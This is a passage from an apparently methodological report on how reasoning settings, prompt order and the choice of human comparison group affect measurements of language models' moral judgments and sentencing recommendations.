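Users can also turn reasoning on or off in many current models. The weights stay the same, so any change in the verdict comes from the setting. Thinking cut Sonnet 4.5's apparent yes-no bias by 0.70 and Haiku 4.5's by 0.31. For Luna, more reasoning left the apparent bias almost unchanged but reduced the hidden pull toward affirming from 0.42 to 0.22. The underlying views can change less than the answers do. Opus 5's ratings of the 18 dilemmas that all the models answered moved by only 0.06 on average between no thinking and maximum thinking.

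A base model usually has no thinking setting. If a researcher compares it with a tuned model that thinks first, the difference includes the effect of thinking, so a fairer comparison would include the tuned model with thinking off. Researchers also need to check how much the model reasoned. At its low setting, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls, so a study that recorded only "thinking on" would have misdescribed nearly all the calls.

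The content of the reasoning also matters. Reblitz-Richardson had models write about either the stakes or a non-moral topic, at the same length, before acting. Only writing about the stakes brought OLMo's and Llama's actions closer to their own moral judgments, so extra text alone doesn't explain the change. In other scenarios, where following a written rule would harm someone who wasn't present, reasoning still moved OLMo toward the rule. If this carried over to sentencing, a model with a mandatory minimum in its prompt might become harsher after reasoning.

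Lee and colleagues found that models gave fewer double "no" answers when told to think step by step or to state a moral principle first, and more when told to answer first and then argue against their answer. The first two prompts also produced more double "yes" answers, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

### Which people count as the standard?

Tuning can move a model's answers closer to those of one group of people and further from those of another. Suppose tuning lowers the recommended sentence for Dana from 24 months to 12. If a survey sample averages 10 months and judges would have given 30, the tuned model is closer to the survey sample than the base model was, but further from the judges.

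Reddit voters, survey participants and judges also perform different tasks. The voters decide whether someone behaved badly, while survey participants choose a penalty and have no responsibility for the result. Judges, including those in the Korean acquittals, have evidence that a summary leaves out. The best control is to give people exactly the text and answer options that the models received.

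Wu and Shi mostly followed this rule, and their free-text data show what can go wrong without it. They had a language model sort both the human and the Gemma explanations by motive. When the insurance employee reported his colleagues, the language model's first pass found duty in 51% to 78% of the human answers, depending on the version. The psychologists who collected these answers had found it in only 33% to 46%. For Gemma's answers, the language model's figures were 25% to 35%. Compared with the psychologists' figures, these would have made Gemma look only slightly less inclined than people to mention duty, but the difference was much larger when the same coder sorted both sets of answers.

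Whether a tuned model looks lenient also depends on which average it is compared with. Suppose ten people recommend sentences of 0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 6, 12, 12, 24 and 120 months for Dana. The mean is 18 months, mostly because of the 120-month recommendation, while the median is 6. A tuned model that recommends 12 months is more lenient than the mean and harsher than the median. Reporting that six of the ten people chose a shorter sentence and two chose a longer one describes the model's position better than either average.
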